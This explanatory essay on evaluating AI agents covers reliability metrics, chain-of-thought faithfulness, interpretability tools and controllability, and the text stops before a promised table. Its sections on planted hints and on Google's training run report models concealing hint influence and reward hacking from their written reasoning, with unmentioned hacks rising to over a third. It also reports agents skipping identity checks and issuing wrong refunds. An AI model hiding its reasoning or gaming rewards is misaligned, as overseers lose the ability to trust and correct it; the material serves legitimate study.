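The size of a reward and the number of dates in a request each help predict results on only one kind of task. A general-purpose model needs an assessor whose features apply to nearly all its tasks. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built such an assessor from 18 scales that rate a task's demands.

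Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the task is and how long it would take a competent person, since a model may solve a familiar problem from memory or fail at a long one because small errors accumulate. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more", with a written description and three sample tasks for every level. For example, a puzzle in which Sally looks for her marble where she left it, although Anne has moved it, might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess.

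Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. GPT-4o rated every question on every scale. To check these ratings, five people rated a sample and agreed on a level for each question. Agreement between GPT-4o and this human consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 would be perfect.

Next, they gave the questions to 15 language models and plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand on each scale. At each level, they used only questions that had no higher demand on any other scale, so that a hard calculation, for example, would not lower a model's score for knowledge of chemistry. They then fitted an S-shaped curve, called a characteristic curve, to the points. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which its curve crosses a 50% success rate. For knowledge of natural science, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability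 of 4.3.

Unlike an average score, ability does not depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. Llama answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly. If the test had contained 500 copies of each level 5 question, Llama's score would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3. Comparing a model's ability with a question's demands can also suggest why the model failed. If a question demands level 5 knowledge of chemistry and little else, a model with an ability of 2 probably failed because it didn't know the chemistry.

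The assessor is a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. It takes the 19 numbers for a question and returns the probability that a particular model will answer correctly. Each model needs its own assessor, trained on that model's results.

Zhou and colleagues compared this assessor with two others. One was a random forest that used word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words). The other was a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, which they fine-tuned (trained further) to predict success from the text of the question. They tested all three on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks that they had left out of the training data, and on whole benchmarks left out in the same way. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate of the 15 models.

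| Test questions | Measure | Demand scales | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | Discrimination | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| | Calibration error | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| New tasks | Discrimination | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| | Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| New benchmarks | Discrimination | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |
| | Calibration error | 0.037 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

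On familiar tasks, the scales were no better than the fine-tuned model at distinguishing successes from failures, but their predictions were better calibrated. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training a predictor on the ratings took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. The scales had a clearer advantage on new benchmarks, where word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing.

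For a release decision, the results on new benchmarks matter most, because users will give the system tasks that no test included. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, which shares several authors with this study, describes the assessor as having "nearly perfect calibration and high discrimination power". This fits the results on familiar tasks, but on new benchmarks a discrimination of 0.747 means the assessor ranks a failure above a success about a quarter of the time. The decline was steeper for some of the strongest models. Discrimination for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15, fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.882 to 0.826.

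Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to benchmarks whose demands overlap too little and which have too few questions hard enough for the best models. If they are right, a broader set of questions would help, but they did not test this. *Nature* published the study in 2026, and Microsoft's *ADeLe*, named after the method, presents the method as a way to predict performance on new tasks. The figures above come from the 2025 preprint, whose models are much weaker than those in use in late 2026. The questions were also all text with a single answer to mark, whereas an agent takes many steps, which may differ each time.

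### How reliable are agents?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents by making them repeat tasks. The study ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline and can change bookings or issue refunds. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

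Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then changed the conditions by having GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction, making tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changing the names and formats of data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, and a language model checked the record for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount. They calculated 12 metrics from the results, each between 0 and 1, with higher scores better.

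| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed |
| | Mix of actions | Similarity between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | Falls as cost, time and similar quantities vary more between runs |
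| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with tool failures, divided by the normal rate |
| | Environment | Success rate with changed names and formats, divided by the normal rate |
| | Prompts | Success rate with paraphrased instructions, divided by the normal rate |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the calibration error |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a success had higher stated confidence than a failure |
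| | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the violations (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) |

In this table, "predictability" means only how well the agent's own confidence matches its results, which is narrower than its meaning elsewhere. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier metric. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

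To illustrate outcome consistency, suppose two agents each attempt three tasks five times, and each agent succeeds in 8 of its 15 runs. The first succeeds 5, 3 and 0 times on the three tasks, so its success rates p are 1, 0.6 and 0. The second succeeds 3, 3 and 2 times, so its rates are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4.

First agent: (1² + 0.2² + (−1)²) / 3 = 2.04 / 3 = 0.68

Second agent: (0.2² + 0.2² + (−0.2)²) / 3 = 0.12 / 3 = 0.04

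Staff can rely on the first agent for one task and keep it away from another. They can't do this with the second, although its average is the same.

The consistency metric is closely related to the formal definition of predictability. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the best possible forecast has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), as with the biased coin. Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), the best expected Brier score for an assessor that knows only the task is (1 − consistency) / 4. This is 0.08 for the first agent and 0.24 for the second. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, so even the best possible assessor would barely improve on that for the second agent.

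With only five runs, the metric slightly overstates consistency, because an agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average 0.20 instead of 0. The metric also falls when a model begins to solve a task that it used to fail every time. Going from zero to three successes in five runs lowers the score for that task from 1 to 0.04, although the model has improved. Low consistency therefore partly reflects tasks at the edge of a model's ability.

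### What improved in 24 months

Overall reliability rose only slightly over the 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured airline tasks make consistent behaviour easier, but add that differences in difficulty or test procedure may also explain the gap.

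Outcome consistency stayed low in all the models. An agent that succeeds in 60% of its runs has a 99% chance of solving a task at least once in five attempts, but only an 8% chance of solving it every time. A demonstration shows the first figure, while the second matters more to a hospital that gets the same request every day. Across runs, the agents tended to choose similar types of action but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

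Most agents handled failing tools and changed formats well. Paraphrased instructions caused more trouble, and the size of the effect varied greatly between models. This matters to the hospital because its callers will rarely use the same wording as its tests.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues think developers may have trained their models for better calibration, though they can't confirm it. A simpler possible explanation is that the agents succeed more often. An agent that always reports 90% confidence becomes better calibrated when its success rate rises from 60% to 85%, but its discrimination doesn't change, because it reports the same confidence for tasks it completes and tasks it fails.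 The GAIA results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

Faulty tests can distort these measurements. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident. Almost every agent had better predictability and safety on the 26 sound airline tasks than on the full set of 50.

Newer models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and most of their violations had low or medium severity. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations.

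### Objections to the study

Two benchmarks cover very little of what agents do, and 26 airline tasks are a small sample even of airline work. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this and call their framework a starting point. They also ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps. A different scaffold might check its own work or retry more carefully, so the results apply to particular combinations of model and scaffold. They plan to test widely used scaffolds such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex.

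The safety results rely on a language model to judge violations, and it may miss some or flag some that did not occur. The researchers leave human-checked safety metrics to future work. Until those are available, the fall in violations is weaker evidence than the consistency results, which compare runs of the same task.

The agents also stated their confidence only after finishing a task, when a wrong refund might already have gone out. Their confidence figures can therefore help staff decide what to check, but not which tasks to withhold from the agents. Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking for external warning signs during a task, such as a sudden change in how often the agent calls its tools. An assessor like that of Zhou and colleagues could give a forecast before the task starts, but the study did not test one with these agents.

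The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Companies have since released more capable ones, so the slow progress up to mid-2026 may not have continued. The researchers recommend repeating such tests at regular intervals, partly because the tools and data around an agent change too. They also set the randomness of the models' word choice to zero where they could, so agents with ordinary settings may be less consistent than these results suggest.

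A more basic objection is that reliability needs no separate measurement, because a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only of an agent that never fails, and that current agents are far from that. Their reply is convincing for agents that fail often, since the two agents in the example above have the same success rate but very different uses. Measuring reliability separately becomes less important as accuracy rises. An agent that fails at random in 1% of runs has an outcome consistency of 0.96, and its unpredictable failures would not matter for many purposes, though they would if one of them could kill a patient.

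The researchers argue that users can leave out metrics that don't suit their purpose, such as consistency when someone wants different ideas each time. They also argue that the required reliability should depend on whether a person checks the result. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a good assistant for a receptionist, but unacceptable for answering calls at night with nobody monitoring them.

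### Predicting rare harms

An assessor learns from failures, so it has few examples to learn from when a harm is rare. If a harm occurs once in 10,000 tasks, a test set as large as that of Zhou and colleagues would contain one or two examples. Good average calibration doesn't help much either. Their assessor's calibration error on familiar tasks was 0.011, about 100 times the rate of such a harm.

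A forecast can still be useful when most of its warnings are false. Suppose an assessor flags 80% of the calls that would lead to a harm of this kind and 10% of the harmless ones. Its discrimination would be 0.85, about as good as the results on familiar tasks. Among 100,000 calls it would flag eight of the ten harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so staff would have to take about 1,250 calls to prevent one harm. At 72 cents of lost savings per call, preventing one harm would cost $900, which is worthwhile if the harm is worth $20,000. However, it is hard to verify that the assessor catches 80%, because that takes a large number of harmful cases.

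Predicting whether a system will succeed is also different from predicting whether it will cause harm. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller offered a booking number. A test that scores only the result would count this as a success, and an assessor trained on such scores would learn to predict success in similar cases. Zhou and colleagues' scales rate a task's demands and a model's abilities, but they reveal little about what the model is inclined to do. In *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the study's co-authors hopes to extend the method to such inclinations.

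The agent study measures rule-breaking directly, but on a small scale. Its 26 airline tasks give 130 ordinary runs per model. By the rule of three, a model with no severe violations in those runs could still have a true rate of 2.3%, or more if repeated runs of a task tend to fail together. The severity scale stops at 1 for "high", so a disaster counts at most four times as much as a minor lapse. The study also left out deliberate attacks.

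Any forecast also becomes out of date when the system changes. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence from the exact configuration in use. They would have the hospital retest every part affected by a change to the model, the instructions or any of the eight tools. After such a change, an assessor trained on the old agent's results may keep giving confident forecasts based on how the old agent performed.

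## Experiments on whether explanations are true and useful

An assessor learns which calls tend to fail but not why. If staff knew why the agent failed, they could judge whether an update was likely to matter, but for that they would need an explanation that is both true and usable. Experiments measure these qualities separately, and explanations often have one without the other.

### What to measure

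Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the behaviour. Nobody can look up the cause of a language model's answer, so experimenters usually create a known cause by changing something in the input. They check that the answer changes, then see whether the explanation mentions what they changed.

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps someone predict what the system will do in new cases. To measure it, experimenters show two groups of people how the system handled some cases and ask them to predict its behaviour in similar ones. One group also sees the system's explanations, and the experimenters compare the two groups' accuracy.

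An explanation should also improve people's decisions. To test this, experimenters randomly assign people to receive the system's advice with or without explanations, and count how many of their final decisions are right.

An explanation can be useful even if it describes a bad rule. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that says it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". If the explanation is true, a tester can predict which harmless requests the model will refuse and which dangerous ones it will accept.

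### Hints planted in the question

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested whether this reasoning was faithful by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned the hint in only 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same randomly chosen wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases of influence, with rates for individual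 models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

| Hint | Influenced cases | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Hidden data tags give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
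| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

(The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to position A, influenced too few answers to compare.)

The models' reasoning least often revealed the influence of social pressure, the kind of hint the hospital's callers are most likely to give. A caller who says "my doctor thinks it's only indigestion" may influence the agent much as the Stanford professor did, and the agent's reasoning may not show it.

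The percentages depend heavily on the scoring method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion study, rated the same cases 69.7%, 74.4% or 82.6% faithful, depending on the method. For the professor hint, the judge rated 53.9% of cases faithful, while a method that began with a search for key phrases rated 97.3% faithful. A model's reasoning can mention the professor, present the answer as worked out independently and still reach the professor's wrong answer. The phrase search counts this as faithful, but a judge assessing whether the reasoning depended on the hint may not. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its 2025 result, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit, the judging criteria were broader or the model had changed. The rates are therefore most useful for comparing hints or models within one study.

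Chance may also have produced some of the apparent influence. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so single runs are weak evidence about faithfulness. Young reduced the randomness but ran each version of a question only once.

The final answers mentioned the hints much less often than the reasoning did. A rougher keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, though the models had been told to select one answer and had little reason to discuss hints there. Either way, a hospital that stores only what the agent says to callers would lose most of this evidence.

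### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

A developer who finds bad behaviour in a model's reasoning might want to penalise the model for it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident, when a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a reward in training without doing the task as intended. A coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem.

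Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details of the run, which was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so a developer who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, and the share of hacks that it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

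Suppose the model initially took 1,000 shortcuts in a batch of tasks, and this number also rose by 26%, to 1,260. Silent shortcuts would have risen from 112 to 459, while those discussed openly in the reasoning would have fallen by a tenth, from 888 to 801, despite the rise in the total. The 61% fall looks more impressive because it is based on a count of words rather than shortcuts.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the model's reasoning. The model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty was what had stopped the model from mentioning it. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the additional shortcuts, because models can also learn those from ordinary rewards.

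An explanation is evidence about behaviour only if the two tend to change together. Training on the explanation, for instance by penalising some of what it says, can change what the model writes without changing what it does. A likelihood ratio can express how much evidence is lost. Suppose 10% of a model's solutions are shortcuts, and its reasoning never mentions a shortcut when there isn't one. The likelihood ratio for reasoning that mentions no shortcut is then the share of shortcuts that go unmentioned. When that share is 11.2%, as it was before the penalty, such reasoning lowers the probability of a shortcut from 10% to 1.2%. When the share is 36.4%, the probability falls only to 3.9%. A safety reviewer who didn't know about the penalty would therefore underestimate the probability of a shortcut by a factor of about three.

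Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Even without such penalties, the reasoning can still be incomplete. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues rewarded models only for their answers, the models learned to exploit hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Incomplete reasoning can still be worth reading, since the model in Google's run initially disclosed almost 89% of its shortcuts. But future models may write down less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra would use a technique called recurrent depth to do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of steps.

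### Predicting new cases from an explanation

Planted hints work as a test only if the model follows them, and better models are less easily misled. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore measured simulatability in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, meaning how well an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. They reason that a faithful explanation should help because it reveals how the model decides.

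The hospital could measure this with its own staff. Suppose 20 receptionists read how the agent handled several calls, and each predicts, for each of ten similar calls, whether the agent will transfer it to a nurse. They get 140 of 200 predictions right, or 70%. Another 20 receptionists do the same task but also read the agent's explanations, and they get 158 right, or 79%.

simulatability gain = 79% − 70% = 9 percentage points

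normalised gain = (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30

The explanations removed 30% of the errors. Without the comparison group, the hospital might have credited them with the full 79% accuracy, although receptionists could achieve most of that by reading the calls. The gain is also uncertain. Its margin of error would be about 8.5 points if all 400 predictions were independent, but ten predictions by the same person are not independent, so the margin is probably larger. The hospital would need to test more receptionists to be confident that the explanations helped at all.

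Many studies have the same predictor answer twice, as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes. The predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and a new question, then sees them again with an explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used two similar phases with both people and language models. People may do better the second time just because they have thought for longer, which is a reason to use separate groups with and without explanations.

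Mayne and colleagues gave 18 models descriptions of, for example, a patient who might have heart disease, and asked each model for a yes-or-no judgement and an explanation. Five other language models then predicted each model's answers on new cases, which were real records that differed from the original case in at most two features, such as age or type of chest pain. Seeing the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for all 18 models, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%.

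Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it steered the car into the men. A reader who believed the stated principle would have wrongly predicted that it would let the car continue.

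Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations produced a normalised gain 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some knowledge about themselves that other models lack. But the substitutes still achieved about nine-tenths of the original gain. Most of the benefit apparently came from a sensible account of why any model might give that answer, so a high simulatability score does not prove that an explanation is faithful. The score is also an average over short, structured questions that gave the model no obvious reason to mislead. Mayne and colleagues warn that it may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

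### Explanations from inside the model

Researchers can also try to explain a model's behaviour by studying its activations rather than asking the model. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder breaks them down into features with labels such as "medical emergency". A natural-language autoencoder describes activations in sentences, and an activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about them.

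Researchers often score such tools in auditing games. They train a model to have a hidden quirk, such as a secret objective, and then ask an investigator to find it. The score is how much better the investigator does with the tool than without it. All three kinds of tool have helped investigators in these games.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tools also explain behaviour that nobody planted. An AI investigator looked for unexpected responses from models to prompts drawn mostly from real conversations. On one prompt, Google's open model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short function that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had misled it.

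These experiments supplied the correct answers for a prediction test. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated whether a given edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as effective if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was no more than 15 points. Some predictors could also consult one of the tools up to five times.

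None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for both main target models and for predictors from three companies, and further attempts to find better prompts and settings made no difference. The tools usually detected both the feature the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output contained an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the effective edits.

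Karvonen and colleagues suggest that auditing games are easier than explaining natural behaviour because a planted quirk stands out. For example, a model might internally represent a word that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of natural behaviour is usually in the conversation itself, among many other details that the model also represents. A good score in an auditing game is therefore evidence that a tool can detect quirks like the planted ones, but only weak evidence that it can explain why a deployed model made an ordinary mistake.

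The negative result has limits too. The main targets were two fairly small open models, and the predictors could only read activations, not alter them to see what happened. Editing the prompt could also reveal the cause of every behaviour tested, whereas companies use these tools mainly for questions that prompt edits can't settle, such as whether a model has recognised a test without saying so. The tools may do better on those questions, but nobody can check their answers, so their failure on the checkable ones is a reason for caution.

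The hospital may find the investigation method more useful than the tools. An investigation cost about $1 to $2. Staff could take a call that the agent mishandled, replace "next Friday" with a date, and run both versions 30 times. This would show whether the phrase caused the error, so staff would not have to rely on the agent's own explanation.

Karvonen and colleagues also used the results of such edits to train two models to predict their own behaviour. Both improved on new kinds of questions, so explanations can still be useful after a model is trained on them. Google's penalty depended on the content of the reasoning, whereas this training rewarded predictions that matched measured behaviour. Training models to give open-ended explanations was less successful. On new cases, these explanations made specific claims that were often wrong, which misled strong predictors. The study found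 no sign that models have special access to their own workings. When two small models were trained on the same data about one of them, the other predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. This conflicts with what Mayne and colleagues concluded, though the two studies used different models and tests.

### Feeling able to predict

People may think they understand a system when they don't. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a questionnaire to measure how predictable a system seems to its users. They started with 60 statements, revised them with the help of six experts and 25 interviews, and ended up with six. Users rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and their score is the average. Two statements are about whether users have seen enough of the system, for example "I observed enough system responses to predict how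 the system behaves". Two are about whether it behaves consistently and for reasons users can identify, and two are directly about predictability.

In the first study, 200 people saw an imaginary system sort coloured shapes into two classes. The researchers varied how many examples people saw and how random the system was, and the scores differed between these conditions as intended. The six ratings were so closely related that their average is enough for most purposes.

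A second study, also of 200 people, compared the feeling with actual ability. Participants saw 20 restaurant reviews that a simple program had classified as positive or negative, and then predicted its output for new ones. The program added up scores for individual words, so it made systematic mistakes with phrases such as "wasn't good". Some participants saw a heatmap or bar chart showing how much each word had counted. Others saw no explanation, and two groups saw versions of the program with random noise.

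The predictability score had almost no correlation with the number of correct predictions (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Heatmaps made people feel more able to predict the program than bar charts did, but neither format significantly improved their predictions. Noise made predictions worse without making people feel less sure. People who trusted the program more predicted it less accurately. When the researchers controlled for trust and other factors, a higher predictability score did go with somewhat better predictions.

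The explanations in this study were faithful, because the word scores determined the result. They still didn't help, perhaps because the charts showed how much a word counted but not whether it counted as positive or negative. Each group had only 25 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. It does show that the hospital has to test whether its staff understand the agent by asking them to predict what it will do, not by asking them if they understand it.

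### Effects on decisions

Better predictions don't guarantee better decisions either. Schuff and colleagues review earlier studies, many of which found that people made better decisions when AI advice came with explanations. Later studies found that explanations can also make people more willing to accept wrong advice, and that people sometimes prefer and trust interfaces that make them perform worse.

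An overall accuracy figure can hide this. Suppose a receptionist checks 100 of the agent's bookings, 90 right and 10 wrong. Without explanations, she approves 88 of the right ones and catches 5 of the wrong ones, making 93 correct decisions. With explanations, she approves all 90 right ones but catches only 3 wrong ones, which also makes 93. If a wrong booking does more harm than an unnecessary correction, the explanations have made things worse. An experiment on decisions should therefore report results separately for correct and incorrect advice, and include enough incorrect advice to measure how often people catch it.

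### Can accuracy replace explanation?

Some philosophers doubt that decisions need explanations at all. In 2019, Alex John London argued that medicine often does without them. Doctors could see that aspirin relieved pain, so they prescribed it for about 70 years without knowing how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium on the same basis. Plausible theories about how treatments work have also led doctors to adopt some that turned out to be useless or harmful. On this view, the hospital should find out how accurately the agent performs in a proper test, and should not accept an explanation instead.

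The usual reply is that knowing the mechanism justifies extending a result beyond the conditions tested. Suppose the hospital has tested its agent only on calls from adults about themselves, and now wants to accept calls from parents about babies. If staff know that the agent recognises emergencies mainly from words for pain, they can expect it to miss some emergencies in babies, because a parent is more likely to describe a fever or unusual sleepiness.

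London's side can answer that the hospital should test the agent on calls about babies. This is a good answer for an appointment agent, since such tests are far cheaper than drug trials and the hospital can repeat them after every update. It is less convincing for a general-purpose model, whose developer can't list all the conditions to test. It also fails for harms too rare to appear in a test and for models that behave differently when they detect one. In those cases, somebody has to extrapolate from the tests, and accuracy alone is no reason to think that the results will hold outside them.

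That argument shows why a true account of the mechanism would be valuable, but not that today's explanations provide one. By the end of Google's run, the model hid more than a third of its shortcuts, and the tools that read activations could not identify what had caused ordinary mistakes. Experiments that edit the input partly avoid this problem. They can show that words for pain affect the agent's response without revealing how the model processes them, much as a trial can show that aspirin relieves pain without revealing how it works.

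This kind of evidence supports restrictions better than it supports release. Once the hospital has confirmed one cause of missed emergencies, it has reason to keep the affected calls away from the agent, even if there are other causes it hasn't found. The hospital would have to know that there are no other causes before it could conclude that the agent is safe for babies.

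## Experiments on steering, correcting and stopping AI systems

Even if the hospital can't rule out unknown causes of failure, it can limit the damage as long as staff notice a failure and act before it harms a patient. Researchers have measured parts of this ability, such as whether a model responds to steering and how fast people react. But they use "controllability" in different senses, and a system can be controllable in one sense but not another.

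### Three meanings of controllability

In control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, a system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can bring it from any state to any other in finite time. The simplest case is a linear system, whose state changes by the rule

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

Here x is a list of n numbers describing the state, u is the input, and the matrices A and B describe how the system responds. The system is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, which means the inputs can push the state in n independent directions. Suppose one heater warms two rooms equally. The operator can't warm one room without the other, so the system isn't controllable, even though the heater works.

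This definition requires only that suitable inputs exist, not that anyone knows them. It covers bad states as well as good ones, so a language model would be fully controllable in this sense, by attackers as much as by its owner, if every possible output had some prompt that could produce it.

ISO/IEC's specification is about intervention by an outside controller, which may be an authorised person or another system. The controller must be able to observe the AI system's state, and the AI system must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A booking agent with a detailed log but no pause button fails the second requirement. The specification calls a system "out of control" if it is in an unsafe or uncertain state and can't receive or execute workable instructions, for instance because a connection has failed.

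ISO 26262, a standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, instead estimates how many people could avert the harm if something went wrong. ISO (2018) defines four classes, which cover passengers and bystanders as well as drivers.

| Class | Who can avoid the harm | Example of a fault and the response |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | The radio suddenly gets louder; the driver keeps driving |
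| C1 | More than 99% of people | A window closes by itself; the driver moves an arm out of the way |
| C2 | 90% to 99% | A bus door opens beside a standing passenger, who grabs the handrail |
| C3 | Less than 90% | The brakes fail; the driver steers around obstacles |

Engineers combine the class with the severity of the possible injury and with exposure, which in this standard means how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. The combination determines how rigorously they must develop the system, from level A (mildest) to level D (strictest). If a fault could kill someone and the situation arises on almost every drive, C1 leads to level B, C2 to level C and C3 to level D.

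The percentages are more precise than the evidence supports. The standard accepts a test in which all 20 drivers cope with the fault as support for class C2, and it states that this proves 85% controllability with 95% confidence. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3/20 is 15%. But C2 begins at 90%. A fault that only 89% of drivers can handle belongs in C3, yet it would pass this test about one time in ten. Proving 90% with the same confidence would take 29 drivers without a failure, and proving the 99% needed for C1 would take 299. ISO concedes that a test of that size may not be feasible and allows expert judgement instead, so a C1 rating can rest on weaker evidence than a C2 rating even though it makes a stronger claim about drivers.

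Ellims and Monkhouse (2018), engineers at a company that makes in-wheel electric motors, make a related complaint in *Agonising Over ASILS*. They found that the standard offers example classes but little help with building the evidence for one. They regard controllability as the critical factor, because engineers can do little about how badly a crash injures people or how often people drive on motorways.

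All this assumes a driver. ISO puts highly automated functions with the driver out of the loop in class C3, and *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) predicts that the class will generally rise to C3 from automation level 3, at which the car drives itself and a person takes over on request. By the same reasoning, an appointment agent that answers calls at night with nobody listening would be in C3. It could still be used, but that would require much more confidence in the agent itself.

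### Tests of steering

Steering a language model means deliberately adjusting its behaviour using few resources. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four things that can be changed: the prompt, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations, and the procedure that picks its output words. Most of the recent tests compare prompts with changes to activations. One common method, contrastive activation addition, uses pairs of examples in which one shows the wanted behaviour and the other doesn't. It averages the differences between their activations and adds the result to the model's activations as it writes, at a strength the user sets.

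Stronger steering doesn't always give more control. Miehling and colleagues increased a small Qwen model's attention to its instructions. Beyond a certain strength, the model followed the instructions less well and its answers got worse.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that tests how precisely models can be steered. It covers personality, sentiment and language features, with 24 targets in each, divided equally among three levels. Level 1 specifies what to express, such as enthusiasm. Level 2 specifies how to express it, such as with celebratory emphasis, and level 3 specifies the exact wording, such as the word "hooray". Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated each answer from 0 to 4 on how well it expressed the target, how well it followed the user's request and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic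 mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low, so an answer that includes "hooray" but ignores the question scores badly.

The table gives this mean for Gemma-2-9B, one of three small open models in the study, averaged over the three subject areas.

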